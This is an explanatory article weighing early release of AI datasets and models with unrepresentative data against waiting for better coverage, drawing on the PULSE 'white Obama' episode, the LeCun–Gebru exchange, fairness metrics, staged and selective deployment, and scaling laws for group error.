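# Releasing imperfect AI datasets and models early, or waiting for representative data

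## The choice between early release and representative data

Developers train AI systems on datasets of examples, such as photographs, medical scans, recorded speech and text. These datasets often cover some groups of people far worse than others, and the resulting systems usually make more mistakes on the groups with few examples. Developers often know about the gap before they release anything. They can release the dataset or model anyway and correct it later, or they can wait until they have representative data, meaning data that cover the people the system will serve well enough for its purpose. How much harm either choice does depends on whether the corrections are made and how much people lose by going without the system during a delay.

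In June 2020 a small research tool set off a public argument about this choice.

### PULSE and the photo of Barack Obama

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues at Duke University, 2020) presented a method for turning a tiny, blurred photo of a face into a sharp one. The method searches among the faces that StyleGAN, an image generator from Nvidia, can produce. It shrinks a candidate face, compares the result with the blurred input, adjusts the candidate and repeats this 100 times. The output is an imaginary person whose photo would look like the input when shrunk. The method cannot recover the original face's lost detail, because many different faces shrink to the same few pixels.

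Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reported that the programmer Denis Malimonov built an easy-to-use online demo of the method. It went up on 19 June. The next day, a Twitter user gave it a pixelated but recognisable photo of Barack Obama and got back an image of a white man. The demo also turned photos of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez into images of white women.

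The Duke group wrote on the project's page that the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset" behind StyleGAN, while allowing for other causes, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't) ...* (2020). That dataset, Flickr-Faces-HQ, holds 70,000 photos from Flickr. In a revised version of their paper, Menon and colleagues tested possible causes and found that widening or narrowing the region of the search made no difference, and neither did restarting it from many random points. They concluded that StyleGAN itself was the cause, and cited an earlier count in which 72.6% of its generated faces were White and 10.1% Black. However, the artist Mario Klingemann told The Verge that a different search through the same StyleGAN gave him more varied faces for the Obama photo, which would make PULSE partly responsible.

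Menon and colleagues tested the tool, without retraining it, on 100 photos per group from FairFace, a dataset balanced by race. They counted how often it found any face that shrank back to the input, so a white man returned for a photo of Obama would count as a success if his face met that condition. The tool succeeded in 79.2% of attempts with Black faces, 83.4% with White faces and 90.2% with Latino faces. *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, incorrectly reported that the researchers had trained the system on more diverse data and reached an accuracy of 79 to 90 percent, depending on race.

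Four years later, a different team, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), ran the retraining experiment in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*. They trained PULSE and four rival methods twice, once on FairFace, with about 87,000 photos spread almost evenly over seven racial categories, and once on a subset of about 20,000 photos, more than 80% of them of White people. They then tested each method on 200 faces per category, using a classifier to check whether the sharpened face kept the race of the original. PULSE, the method that had caused the row, changed the race in 65% of cases after the mostly White training and in 59% after the balanced training. A newer method called DDRM improved from 68% to 36%. None of the five passed a statistical test for treating the categories equally. The balanced set was also more than four times as large, so the comparison somewhat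 overstates the benefit of balance.

### LeCun and Gebru

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to the Obama image on 21 June: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He added that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on photos from Senegal. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and had helped show that commercial face analysis worked worst on darker-skinned women. She replied that she was sick of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote, as Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* records.

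The next day LeCun clarified that his claim concerned this one model and that he had not written that biased data was the only cause of bias. He listed five causes: the data, the features a designer chooses, the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and the way people deploy it. He still held that data was the main source in modern systems, which learn their own features, and that the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category appears in training. In a conference tutorial that month, Gebru argued that many colleagues had accepted the need for diverse datasets but stopped there, ignoring social and structural problems. They were partly addressing different questions, since LeCun was explaining one model's output and Gebru was objecting to an account of harm that ends with the dataset. On 25 June LeCun apologised for how he had communicated. Gebru replied that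 he had not acknowledged a pattern of marginalisation, and a few days later LeCun left Twitter.

Asked whether researchers should take more care over data, LeCun said that this was more the duty of engineers, because bias does far more damage in a product that people use than in a research paper. *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (Kurenkov, 2020) collects the replies. Many researchers objected that others build published models into products unchanged. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, told The Verge that research sets the norms for engineering. LeCun answered that he had never denied this. David Ha of Google argued that a field that measures its progress on biased data will build the bias into its methods, so telling engineers to retrain later does not help much.

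LeCun was surely right about the stakes, and the PULSE paper supports Ha's worry. The paper tested the tool on CelebA HQ, the accepted test dataset for this task, where almost 90% of the faces are white, and the failure rate was zero. Once an open demo existed, the public found the fault in about a day, which Kurenkov counts in favour of demos. The episode illustrates much of the wider case both for and against early release.

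In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) used pictures of animals to separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. They trained StyleGAN2, a later version of the generator, on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then gave PULSE blurred test pictures in the same proportions, so the training data matched the test population exactly. PULSE still turned about 80% of the cats into dogs, but only 2% of the dogs into cats.

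The reason is a short piece of probability. Suppose that even the most cat-like blur is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The chance that the original was a dog is then at least

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

A method that always gives the most probable answer will therefore draw a dog every time. Jalal and colleagues proposed picking answers at random instead, in proportion to their probabilities. In the sharpest of their four settings, this method got 70 of 125 cats and 59 of 500 dogs wrong, compared with 101 cats and 10 dogs for PULSE. Total errors rose from 111 to 129, and the error rate was still higher for cats (56%) than for dogs (12%). Changing the algorithm can shift errors between groups, but some of the disadvantage remains when the inputs are blurred and the minority is small.

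### Three meanings of "representative"

The cats and dogs also show how slippery the word is, since that training set was representative in the ordinary sense. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found no accepted mathematical definition. They single out two competing ideas. A *miniature* has the same proportions as the population. *Coverage* requires that every relevant part of the population appear, in whatever proportion. For decisions about release it helps to split coverage further, because a single example of a group satisfies it in the weakest sense and teaches a model next to nothing. Three meanings then matter:

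- **Proportional:** each group's share of the data equals its share of the population.
- **Equal numbers:** every group has as many examples as every other.
- **Enough of each:** every group has enough examples for the system to learn the task on its members.

Take a population that is 90% group A, 9% group B and 1% group C, and suppose that a system needs 500 examples of a group to work acceptably on it. (The 500 is invented. The real number varies with the task and with how much the groups have in common.)

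| Dataset | A | B | C | Proportional | Equal numbers | Enough of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | yes | no | no |
| Second | 300 | 300 | 300 | no | yes | no |
| Third | 9,000 | 900 | 500 | no | no | yes |

Underrepresentation is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that a group makes up a smaller share of the examples than of the people the system serves, or that it has too few examples to learn from. Group C is underrepresented in the first dataset only in the latter sense.

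How much more data a developer must collect before release depends on which meaning of "representative" they choose. To get from the first dataset to the third, a developer must find 400 more people from group C. To reach 500 people from group C while keeping the proportions, the developer needs a dataset of 50,000, of whom 45,000 belong to group A. A developer who says that representative data are out of reach may have the 50,000-person dataset in mind when adding 400 people from group C would be enough.

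HAM10000, a standard collection of skin lesion images, has about 20 images of light skin for every one of dark skin. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) point out that this may well reflect the source population, for which they cite a ratio of 22 to 1. They tested five image classifiers based on the collection, using 167 images from Bogotá. All five were worse at detecting malignant lesions on darker skin, though the size of the gap is uncertain with so few images.

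The European Union's aviation safety agency is preparing guidance that distinguishes representativeness, which it treats as a match to a prescribed distribution, from completeness, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026).

All three meanings also depend on a list of groups that someone has to choose. Two sexes, six skin types and five age bands make 60 combinations, so 500 examples of each would require 30,000 people. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe an attempt to balance the image collection ImageNet that could handle only one attribute at a time, because combining attributes such as race and gender left too few pictures. A developer also cannot always satisfy every sensible list. Jalal and colleagues proved that when blurred photos do not fully distinguish South Asians from East Asians, no method can represent White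 people, South Asians, East Asians and Asians as a whole equally accurately.

### Measuring who bears the errors

Developers train a system on one set of examples, the training data, and measure how well it has learned on a separate set, the test data. Either set can be unrepresentative without the other. Unrepresentative training data cause errors, while unrepresentative test data hide them. For example, if a system is wrong on 2% of group A and 30% of group B, and group B makes up 5% of the test data, the overall error rate is 3.4%, which looks acceptable.

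The remedy is to report group error, the rate at which the system is wrong for members of one group. Measuring it reliably also takes enough test examples from each group. Menon and colleagues used 100 photos per group and made five attempts on each. At that sample size, a success rate near 80% has a margin of error of roughly four to eight percentage points either way, so the difference they found between Black and White faces could be due to chance.

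Many systems look for something, such as a tumour or a qualified applicant, and a missed case then does a different kind of harm from a false alarm. The equal opportunity gap deals with missed cases. For each group, take the people who truly have the condition and compute the share that the system recognises:

recognised true cases / all true cases.

The gap is the difference between two groups' shares. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 melanomas on light skin and 70 of 100 on dark skin, the gap is 20 percentage points. The classifier's accuracy on harmless moles doesn't affect the gap.

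An equal opportunity gap of zero does not mean equal outcomes. If a disease is rarer in one group, a perfect classifier will flag a smaller share of that group. Poe and El Mestari (2023) use facts like this in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* to argue that much work on fairness has the wrong target, because an accurate model built on a representative sample will reproduce whatever differences exist in the population. This is a serious objection to demanding equal outcomes by group, but a much weaker objection to using the equal opportunity gap, which a perfectly accurate model would close.

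The objection also depends on the recorded diagnoses being correct. Label bias occurs when they are wrong more often, or in one direction, for one group. Suppose doctors miss 20 of every 100 melanomas on dark skin and record the images as harmless. A model that learns to find only the other 80 will appear to detect every melanoma when tested against those records, though it really detects 80%. More images from the same clinics would repeat the mistake in both the training and test data, so a developer could wait years for a larger dataset and still not see the problem.

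### What is being released

The Obama image came from a chain of releases, each of which needs a different fix. The first release was a dataset of Flickr photos. A dataset harms nobody directly, but its makers lose control of it once others have copies. They also can't control its derivatives, the datasets and models that people build from it, such as StyleGAN.

CelebA HQ served as a *benchmark*, a fixed dataset and scoring rule for comparing systems. A flawed benchmark misleads everyone who relies on its scores, and it is hard to correct because researchers keep using the old test, even when they know its faults, so that they can compare new results with old ones.

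PULSE and StyleGAN were *research models*. Within days the Duke group made a post-release correction, meaning any change made after others have begun to use a dataset, benchmark or model. The group added a section on bias and a model card, a short standard document on a model's uses and limits. The card described the face version as an art project unfit for identifying anyone. These additions warned careful readers but did not change the model's behaviour, either for the Duke group or for people who had already downloaded the code.

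Early release carries a different risk when a product makes decisions about people. *Image Resolution in Black and White* recounts how police in Detroit arrested a Black man for theft in January 2020 after a face recognition system misidentified him. A company that runs such a system centrally can replace the faulty model for all its customers at once, which the makers of a downloaded dataset cannot do. But replacing the model does not undo the arrest of a man who never chose to use the system.

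## The arguments for releasing early and for waiting

Many of the premises on both sides are factual and can be tested with evidence. Others are moral judgments that experiments can't settle, such as how much extra weight to give to people who are already worse off.

### What outsiders find

Developers can test only for the problems they think of. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in an image captioning system. The team learned only after launch that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Twitter had also tested its photo-cropping tool for bias, yet in 2020 users noticed that its previews tended to show white faces and cut out Black ones. They posted test images and built on one another's results, and the company promised a change.

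Testing misses such faults partly because people use systems in unforeseen ways, and partly because some outputs are harmful only in a particular social setting. Testers may also lack the background to know where to look. Hiring crowdworkers as testers is of limited help, according to Shen and colleagues, because they may not resemble the system's users and they work through set tasks instead of using the system in daily life.

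OpenAI makes a broader version of the argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Under its policy of "iterative deployment", the company releases a model, watches how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI is mainly concerned with misuse and loss of control, but it starts from the same premise, that developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn from tests. It also earns money from its releases, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

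Anyone with access to a company's records could test that premise by comparing the faults the company's own tests found with those that users reported later. The cases in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* can't show how often users miss a fault, because users noticed something in most of them. Some faults are much easier to notice than others. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", that one picture was enough to prove the fault. The researcher Latanya Sweeney found an advert suggesting an arrest record beside a search for her own name, but she had to compare results for many names to show a pattern. Someone whose loan application is wrongly rejected by a system sees only their own rejection and has nothing to compare it with.

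Outsiders also need access to a dataset to find its faults. In 2021, the makers of LAION-400M openly released about 414 million images and captions from the web. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found pornographic and racist material in it. The makers had estimated that less than 1% of the content was explicit, but a crude keyword search flagged 34% of the entries whose captions included "Desi", a word for South Asians.

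Birhane and colleagues nevertheless opposed withdrawing the dataset. They wrote that closing a dataset after an audit is "often a step backwards", because it does little about the underlying problems. Companies' private datasets almost certainly have the same faults, and outsiders can't check them. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later audit of LAION's data, criticises the growing number of organisations that refuse to let outsiders examine their data. But organisations can give auditors access without releasing a dataset to everyone. Birhane and colleagues thought the likely harm of LAION's permissive licence outweighed the benefits, and they wanted a research-only licence.

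### The cost of delay

People who could benefit from a medical tool may die while its developers collect more data. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, discuss a tool that Cambridge researchers built to predict how breast cancer patients would fare under different treatments. The researchers used the records of almost a million women and no men, although about one patient in a hundred is a man. Men with the disease are 35% more likely to die of it than women, but holding the tool back until it worked for men would have deprived women of it without helping any man in the meantime.

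Philosophers call this *levelling down*, making groups equal by making the better-off group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) cites an analysis of fairness methods for image recognition. Most of the methods improved equal opportunity but reduced the average share of true cases recognised in every group. In cancer screening, such a method would make groups equal by missing more tumours.

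Delay can also harm a group that is poorly represented in the data, if the system would have been better than the care its members now get. Google's DermAssist, an app for identifying skin conditions, grew out of a model trained on 16,530 images, of which 46 showed the darkest skin type. (Google said it gathered more data before the launch.) In Vandersluis and Savulescu's analysis, if the app's main fault on dark skin is false alarms, and these send more people to a specialist in time, the group may gain overall despite the extra worry and expense. But if the app misses cancers, it may do the group more harm than good.

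Only a trial comparing the app with ordinary care could show which is true, and DermAssist had not been tested in one. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that even the benefit to light-skinned patients is "postulated, but not proven".

The obvious objection to early release is that it is unfair, because a tool that works best on light skin first helps people who already get better care. Vandersluis and Savulescu answer with the philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View, which gives more weight, but not infinite weight, to benefits for people who are worse off. A large enough benefit to the better-off group can therefore justify releasing the tool early, though how large it must be is a moral question.

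They also say the argument is weaker for wealthy developers. The Cambridge researchers had little money, whereas Google was worth about $1.5 trillion and could presumably have paid for more images. A company that could have collected the data before launch is partly to blame for any delay.

### Coverage is never complete

If a system must work equally well for everyone before release, critics can always name another group. A breast cancer tool might need more data on men, then on trans women and very young women, and eventually on patients whose condition is unique. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, doubt that equal performance for every subgroup is feasible in medicine, but Vandersluis is a co-author, so this is not independent support. Requiring consent raises a similar problem. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015)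 points out that if everyone affected by a new technology had to agree to it, each person would have a veto, however large the benefit to others.

However, people who want better data first are not necessarily asking for perfection. Sony AI's *What If Fairness Started at the Dataset Level?* (2025) says that fairness and representation "cannot be afterthoughts". It recommends that developers define the diversity they need, choose measurable indicators of it and check the finished dataset against them. Developers can meet that kind of standard. An open-ended standard could block a release forever, but a developer can reduce that risk by publishing a list of groups and the accuracy required for each before collection starts. The risk remains for the rarest groups, because there may not be enough people in the world to learn from.

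### Biased algorithms and biased people

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) compared two studies he had co-written. In the first, the researchers sent employers made-up résumés that differed in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more interview calls. They worked for months before they had any data to analyse. The result did not show which firms had discriminated, and nobody has a reliable way to change a hiring manager's mind.

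The second study examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The researchers could check its recommendations for hundreds of thousands of patients. The algorithm rated Black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients because its developers had measured sickness by past spending on a patient, and the United States spends less on Black patients. Removing the bias would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who got extra help. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would do so.

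Yann LeCun endorsed the column on Twitter, writing "Bias in data can be fixed", according to Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI*. Algorithms may be easier to inspect in principle, but the same article reports that companies were restricting access to theirs. Cathy O'Neil, who audits AI systems, complained that citizens "have no power to even examine or scrutinize" them. Mullainathan had made his argument conditional on "proper regulation", with stored data and a well-funded agency of trained auditors, and said the United States had nothing like this.

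The health algorithm also complicates both arguments. Waiting for data on every patient in the country would not have removed its label bias, but the algorithm had already affected roughly 100 million people by the time the study appeared.

### People who did not choose the risk

Timnit Gebru argues for caution partly because, in the United States, poorer people face more automated decisions than richer people do, and these systems often work worst for groups that are already at a disadvantage. Hence, Gebru (2019) writes in *Race and Gender*, the tools "are most often used on people towards whom they exhibit the most bias". Researchers can test both premises by counting how many people in each group are subject to a system and measuring its error for that group.

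The moral premise is that developers should not impose risks on people without asking them. Van de Poel regards the introduction of any new technology as an experiment on society, because some of its effects become clear only in use. He quotes a European expert group that warned in 2007 of citizens being "routinely" enrolled in such experiments "without negotiation". Medical researchers ask their subjects for informed consent, but requiring it for a new technology would give everyone a veto, and often nobody yet has the information people would need to give it.

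An older proposal would let a group of representatives consent on behalf of those exposed. Van de Poel finds this unsatisfactory too, because if the representatives must be unanimous, any one of them can again veto the decision, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the others have consented. He relies instead on the wider principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and distributing benefits and risks fairly. These principles allow an early release under conditions, but not one in which a developer merely treats the public as unpaid testers.

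Complaints also don't reliably show who is being harmed. Twitter's cropping tool once cut the heads of both women out of a picture of two women and two men. Users reported and tested this too, but it attracted much less attention than the tool's racial bias.

Releasing a model early can distort the data developers would need to correct it. Surveys in Oakland, California, showed that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records of it came mostly from Black neighbourhoods. Gebru describes a study which found that PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, would send officers to those same neighbourhoods. Officers sent there then make more arrests, which become new training data.

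In a made-up case, two districts have equal drug use, but the police begin with 60 recorded offences in one and 40 in the other, and the program always sends patrols to the district with more records. After just 100 more arrests, all in the first district, the records stand at 160 and 40, and the first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%, though nobody's behaviour has changed. Developers can break the loop with independently collected data, such as the drug survey, but early release was meant to postpone the work of collecting it.

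### After the release

*The Need for Governance by Experimentation* notes that calling a release an experiment suggests that someone can stop it or that people can withdraw from it. But nobody can recall downloaded copies, and several withdrawn datasets are still in use.

Errors in a released dataset or model can also pass into whatever is built from it. LAION's makers filtered their dataset with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches an image, and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3. When Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, the caption "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while one calling her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. The filter would have dropped the true caption and kept the false one if both had been on the web.

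This objection applies mainly to downloads, so it is a reason to keep an imperfect system on the developer's own computers, where it is easier to withdraw. That conflicts with the argument for openness, because outsiders can examine a downloaded dataset far more thoroughly than a service they can only query.

Another argument for waiting is that developers lose their reason to make repairs once a product is out, because poor coverage no longer holds up the release and repairs compete with work on new products. Birhane and colleagues add that collecting data is easier than cleaning it. LAION's team estimated that $5,000 would buy at least another billion image-caption pairs, while cleaning such a collection is slow, skilled and often distressing work. ImageNet's makers released it in 2009 but made their main corrections to its pictures of people between 2019 and 2021.

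Publicity can restore the incentive. Twitter changed its cropping after the complaints, and Microsoft and IBM released new face analysis systems within six months of an audit that Gebru had co-written. But after Google announced in 2020 that it had stopped its translation tool from assigning stereotyped genders to occupations, users found the problem in other languages in 2021. Business owners who believed that Yelp's review filter punished firms that didn't advertise filed close to 700 lawsuits, and none succeeded. These examples were famous enough to appear in a research paper, so they are weak evidence of the usual rate of repair. To estimate that rate, someone would have to list known faults and record which ones the developers fixed, how soon, and for whom.

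David Ha's warning about biased benchmarks is an example of a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know its effects, and once they know the effects, it is hard to change. In December 2019, ImageNet's curators recommended removing more than 2,600 of its categories for people, but in 2021 a major image recognition contest still expressly allowed entrants to train on the unfiltered version.

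Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for waiting too, since a developer who delays release also delays finding out its effects. Without a benchmark, a field can't measure its gaps. TWIML AI's *Bias in AI* suggests that researchers routinely consider bias when judging a system, which they could do by reporting error for each group.

### Systems that no data would justify

Everything so far assumes that the system would be worth having if the data were good enough. Axios calls people who want to repair biased systems "bias-fixers" and those who would keep AI out of some decisions "bias-blockers". Mullainathan and LeCun are bias-fixers. Birhane is a bias-blocker who starts by asking whether a tool is "even necessary in the first place". Her examples include programs that supposedly identify a person's sexuality or ethnicity from a photo of their face.

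Critics give several different reasons for barring a system:

- **The task may be impossible.** Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that systems sold to predict job performance or reoffending fail because nobody can predict such things well. This is a factual claim, and anyone with the outcomes can check it.
- **The categories may be wrong.** Gebru objects to software that sorts faces into "male" and "female" however accurate it is. It treats gender as fixed and visible, and it can misgender transgender people or out them in public. More photos would not answer this.
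- **The use may be harmful.** In *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, imagines a perfectly unbiased system for setting interest on payday loans. In California a lender can charge 459% a year on a $100 loan for 14 days, which comes to about $18. Black Americans take out these loans disproportionately, so even a fair algorithm would hurt them most.

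Better prediction could remove the first reason, but the other two would remain even with perfect data. In the third case, a more accurate system might do more damage because it would serve the lender better. TWIML AI similarly asks whether a less biased version of PULSE should exist at all and whom it might harm.

The bias-fixers' best answer is that banning an algorithm leaves the decision to people, who may be worse. The résumé study is good evidence for this in hiring, where somebody has to choose between applicants. It has little bearing on guessing strangers' sexuality from photographs, which nobody needs to do. The two camps are therefore often talking about different systems. They disagree directly about tasks like policing, where someone must make decisions but could make them without a prediction program. By the end of 2019, San Francisco, Oakland and two towns in Massachusetts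 had banned facial recognition, while companies were gathering more photos of underrepresented groups to improve it.

### Middle courses

*Staged release*, in which a developer opens access in steps, responds to both the early side's argument that laboratory tests are not enough and the waiting side's argument that the first version may do harm. Van de Poel favours introducing a technology gradually while developers monitor its effects and improve it. OpenAI lists restricted settings and trusted users as options for riskier models. It presents its initial withholding of GPT-2, a text generator, as part of an older and more cautious outlook. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because the company released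 the model in increments and shared lessons at each stage.

Small release stages often fail to reveal errors that affect small groups. Suppose the first 1,000 users include 10 members of a group for whom a system fails 20% of the time, against 2% for everyone else, and each person uses it once. The developer should expect about 20 failures among the majority and two in the small group. The chance of seeing no failures in the small group is 11% (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). To learn about a group, a developer has to deliberately recruit enough of its members into the early stages.

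Developers who *release with documented limits* let people use the system but tell them where it fails. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the model card, drawing on electronics makers' datasheets and on medicine. Drugs that companies had tested only on men led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required trial results broken down by age, race and gender. Vandersluis and Savulescu would similarly tell patients how accurate the app is for their own group, if it is accurate enough to be useful.

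This approach accepts that the errors will continue and relies on readers to avoid them. In CLIP's model card, OpenAI ruled any deployed use out of scope and warned against image search without thorough testing. LAION's makers still used CLIP to filter their dataset, which Birhane and colleagues argue was not an intended use. A warning also doesn't protect people who never see it, such as a suspect whose photo the police run through a face recognition system. And developers need enough test data to fill in the card. The original validation set for Google's skin model had one image of the darkest skin type among 4,146, too few to calculate an error rate for that group.

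A developer can also *release for testing only*. Outsiders can then find faults that the developer missed, but ordinary users still have to wait for the benefits. The research-only licence that Birhane and colleagues wanted for LAION is one version. Twitter (2021) tried another when it shared the code of its cropping tool and held a week-long contest with cash prizes for people who found further harms in it. The tool had already been in public use. Testers like these look for faults on purpose, whereas many of the users in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* came across them by accident.

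The last option is to *withhold the system where its error is untested*, which Vandersluis and Savulescu call selective deployment. The Cambridge researchers did this when they offered their tool to women only. It protects the excluded group from bad predictions and avoids delaying everyone else, but makes access openly unequal. Vandersluis and Savulescu would accept it only as a temporary measure. They want developers to explain the exclusion, collect the missing data urgently and make it easier for the excluded patients to see a doctor.

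They admit that the option could weaken the incentive to serve minorities. A company could sell a cheaper "majority" version with a vague promise of a better one later, and some groups might never be included. They want regulators to demand a scientific reason for the exclusion and a timely plan to end it. They also limit the argument to cases like theirs, in which the disease is rare in the excluded group. Diabetes, by contrast, disproportionately affects people with darker skin, so developers have plenty of opportunity to collect data from them and a much weaker excuse for leaving them out.

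A developer can withhold individual predictions instead of excluding a whole group. Software can flag low-confidence predictions, or patients whose data look unlike the training data, and pass those cases to a doctor. Goetz and colleagues warn that this software can fail on the same unfamiliar patients as the model, and that it may repeatedly withhold predictions from people in already marginalised groups. They recommend keeping a person involved whenever the result directly affects a patient. If there is no workable way to exclude the patients at risk, Vandersluis and Savulescu favour waiting until the system works reasonably well for underrepresented groups.

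## Theory: how group error falls with data, and when waiting pays

Waiting for representative data is worthwhile only if the extra examples would make the system noticeably better for the people it now serves badly. Researchers have formulas for how fast a group's error falls as examples accumulate. A developer can use these formulas to compare releasing now with waiting, given some assumptions about repairs and about who makes the decisions in the meantime.

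### A scaling law for group error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled a system's error on one group as a sum:

error ≈ σ²/n^p + τ²/N^r + δ

The first term shrinks as the developer adds examples from the group itself, and the second shrinks as the developer adds examples from anyone. The last term never shrinks. The symbols mean:

- n is the number of training examples from the group, and N is the number from all groups together.
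- σ² is the size of the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce.
- τ² is the size of the part that anyone's examples can reduce.
- p and r are the speeds at which those two parts shrink.
- δ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data.

To halve the first term, a developer needs four times as many examples from the group if p is 1/2, and 32 times as many if p is 0.2.

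To see why there are two shrinking terms, suppose the same inputs predict the outcome in the same way for two groups, except that one group's outcomes are always higher by a small constant. A model can learn the shared pattern from everyone's data, but it can learn the constant only from that group's data. If group membership made no difference, σ would be zero and the balance of the data would not matter.

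Part of the floor is chance, since two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. The rest depends on the model's inputs and on the recorded answers, so a developer can sometimes lower the floor without recruiting anyone. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, trained models to estimate diabetes risk from an American health survey. A model that ignored race and ethnicity gave some Asian patients a risk of 1.15% when the true rate was close to 2%. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening test that was likely to benefit them. The model made this mistake because it lacked an input, and more patients of every group would not have corrected it. (There may still be good reasons to leave race out, which the researchers discuss.)

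They found label bias in the same survey. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated risk for everyone, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to have had a diagnosis. The survey also included blood tests, so the researchers could correct the labels for the people already in the data.

The scaling law has a surprising consequence for a developer who cares only about the average error over the whole population. Take a sample of 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, matching their shares of the population, and let p be 1/2 and σ be equal for both. One more example from B lowers B's error 27 times as much as one more from A lowers A's. B counts for only a ninth as much in the average, but the extra example from B is still worth three times as much. Under the law, the best share for each group is proportional to

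(population share × σ²)^(1/(p+1)),

which gives B about 19% of the sample, though it is 10% of the population. Proportional data are therefore not the best choice even for a developer who gives small groups no special priority, unless the small group is also much easier to learn.

### How well the law fits

Rolf and colleagues trained models on many subsets of five datasets, varying both the size of each group and the total size, and fitted the law to the models' errors. They let p and r differ between groups because using the same values for every group did not always fit the results.

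| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Examples that lower the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | whether the thing pictured moves by air or land | animals, vehicles | the group's own |
| ISIC | whether a skin lesion is malignant | patients aged 55 and over, younger patients | the group's own for older patients, both kinds for younger ones |
| Goodreads | the rating that goes with a book review | history, fantasy | mainly the total |
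| Mooc | whether a student earns a certificate | schooling up to secondary level, higher | mainly the total |
| Adult | whether someone earns over $50,000 | women, men | mainly the total |

The fitted curves imply very different waits. On the CIFAR-4 curve, going from 500 animal pictures to 10,000 cuts the error on animals from about 20% to about 5%. For older patients in the skin dataset, p is only 0.2, so a clinic would need 32 times as many images of them to halve its error on them.

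The curves followed the overall trends, but many of the individual estimates were unstable. For fantasy reviews, the fitted floor was essentially zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72, and p was only 0.02. With p this small, the first term hardly falls as data is added, so the fit cannot separate error that no amount of data would remove from error that an enormous amount would remove. A developer needs to make that distinction when deciding whether to wait.

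Rolf and colleagues also tested whether a small pilot could guide a larger collection. They drew 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews, fitted the law, and used it to choose the mix predicted to give the lowest error for whichever group did worse. On average, this mix gave the worse-off group lower error than equal numbers or population shares did, without raising the overall error. However, the recommendations varied a lot across ten pilots. The recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82% for one of 40,000.

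The law also implies that more data never hurt, which experiments on adding and removing groups have contradicted.

A developer who cannot wait might give extra weight to the few examples it has from an underrepresented group. Rolf and colleagues found that such methods helped most when a group's share of the data was tiny, but less than a well-chosen training set would have. Weighting increases the influence of the group's examples on the model but adds no information about the group.

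### Spending a collection budget

Since forecasts from a small pilot are unreliable, it makes sense to collect data in batches and check the results after each one. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, turned this idea into a procedure. The developer first sets a budget, the cost of an example from each group, and a weight for how much each group's results matter. The procedure then runs as follows:

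1. Collect a small starting sample from every group and train a model.
2. Estimate from the latest results how much another batch from each group would improve the weighted total.
3. Buy the next batch from the group with the largest estimated gain.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the money runs out.

Cai and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the best allocation if the estimates in step 2 are right, each extra batch helps less than the one before, and data from one group do not help the others. It also came very close to the best allocation in randomly generated problems with two to ten groups where data from one group did help the others.

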